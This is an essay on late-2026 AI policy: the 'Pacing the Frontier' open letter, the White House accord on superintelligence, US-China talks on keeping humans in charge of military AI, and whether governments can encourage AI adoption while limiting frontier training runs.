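On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

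The letter was a request for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause. Even if the government built and used tools for slowing down, hospitals could keep every model they already had. The signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research, a much narrower target than AI in general.

Amodei published his own proposal, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on September 12. The news agency ANI summarized its three steps as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can warn that a new model is dangerous while the public keeps using the old one. They make a developer more careful but don't necessarily change how fast it develops new models.

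Coordination would affect speed more, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. But in the United States, competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The government could reduce this problem by setting the pace itself or giving the companies a legal exemption.

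Another difficulty is that a government may finish too late if it starts building the tools for a slowdown only after it sees a dangerous model. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politics to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Open-weight models complicate these plans. They make adoption cheap, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and other developers can train it further during a pause. Willison (2026) noted that, shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Anthropic had not signed an open letter supporting such models. Amodei did not want to ban them, but he called for action against large-scale copying through distillation. His approach would leave released models free to use while making it harder for developers behind the frontier to keep up.

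Some politicians want to go further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her demand also applied to AI laboratories, not to tools that hospitals already use.

### Why Trump won't slow developers

President Trump has mostly opposed such limits because he thinks regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In November he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). At a summit in China that month, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

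His argument about value is stronger against a ban on AI than against a pause in frontier scaling. If a hospital can save money with a model it already has, a pause in training doesn't take those savings away. But share prices depend on the profits investors expect, some of which would come from models that don't exist yet. A pause could therefore wipe out a lot of stock market value while hospitals and factories kept most of the benefits of today's AI.

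Bessent said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This makes adoption depend on frontier scaling, because a hospital network may need a defensive model at least as capable as the model used to attack it.

Trump also wants American companies to build their data centers in the United States. He urged communities to demand payment from the companies but not to block the projects, and he announced penalties for companies that build data centers abroad. The penalties could conflict with his own program to export complete packages of American AI. For example, an Indian health ministry might want an American company to build a data center near its hospitals, but Trump's policy could prevent that to keep the compute in the United States.

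His position softened somewhat in November, when he said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and that the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". He did not say whether the rules would slow training.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

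- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The controls apply during both training and deployment, so the accord does affect adoption. If a company noticed that a released model was helping people attack hospitals, it would be expected to act. But the accord has no targets or limits for how widely anyone uses AI. It also doesn't limit the size or speed of training runs, so a company could meet all four commitments while training larger models as fast as before.

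Crowell & Moring points out that many more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and only six companies have signed the accord. A software firm that builds a hospital assistant on GPT-6 Astra has made none of its commitments. The accord is voluntary and suggests only that writing its steps into law may make sense "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has similar requirements for risk management and outside evaluation.

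The accord might slow scaling indirectly if an auditor found serious problems and the board delayed a training run until engineers fixed them. It could also speed up adoption, because hospitals and banks may trust an audited model more. Its effect on the race would then depend on whether the delays from audits outweigh the revenue from extra customers.

### The dialogue with China

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two leaders agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"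 dialogue amid AI tensions*), which was to cover both the risks and the benefits of the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could make frontier development more careful in both countries, but none of these measures would slow it.

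Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, Global Times reported. Trump announced afterward they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details or date. Bessent added the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations.

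That last point is about adoption, because it restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to train more capable models. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. The two governments seem to find it easier to discuss limits on using AI than on building it.

The pledge is still vague. VOA reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how it would work. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved" in the decision, but may only be accepting what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions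 must stay with people.

Both militaries also have reasons to automate. Liao said the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. According to Frudd, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could turn the pledge into one that officials can verify.

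### The same companies and the next model

The main objection to separating adoption policy from frontier-scaling policy is that both depend on the same companies, chips and data centers. A government that promotes adoption also creates millions of customers who want better models and will object to delays.

The best argument that the two policies can be separated is that a government can use a different instrument for each. It could promote adoption while limiting frontier training, for example by requiring approval for training runs above a certain size. A developer that earned more from selling to hospitals could still buy more chips, but it couldn't use them for a run above that size without approval. It would have more reason to spend the money on serving users, so the limit would direct some of the revenue from adoption into further adoption.

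Many users, such as the Chinese factories that use AI but no large models, can also manage without the newest model. A government could improve adoption for years by paying for better data and testing, and the engineers doing this work would not be speeding up a frontier laboratory.

A limit on large training runs would leave developers free to do more with smaller ones. Chinese developers under chip restrictions found ways to get more capability from the same compute, and American developers could do the same. Inspectors might recognize a run that links tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but they would find it harder to tell whether a reasoning model is training on thousands of problems or serving thousands of customers.

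Adoption policy is especially hard to separate from frontier-scaling policy when the AI being adopted writes software. Amodei wrote in June that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this may already be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. A bank and a frontier laboratory can buy the same coding agent. When the agent improves, the bank can update its payment system sooner, but the laboratory can also finish its next experiment sooner. A program that finds tumors on CT scans doesn't speed up AI research in this way, so a state can promote it with much less risk.

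A limit in one country also leaves its users free to choose foreign models. If American developers stopped improving their models while Moonshot or DeepSeek continued, more American companies would choose Chinese models, as Airbnb has. The US government could ban those models, but then American hospitals might have worse tools than their attackers. An agreement with China would solve much of this problem if each side could check the other's large training runs, but the two governments have not agreed to discuss such checks.

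Adoption could also make a limit on the size of training runs harder to pass. Developers with more customers have more money for lobbying, and an agency that has automated its work has a reason to side with its supplier. Yet more than a thousand people at these companies asked the government to prepare for a slowdown while their products were selling faster than ever. By late November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had set such a limit, so for now governments can reduce the effect of adoption on the race mainly through what they fund and buy.
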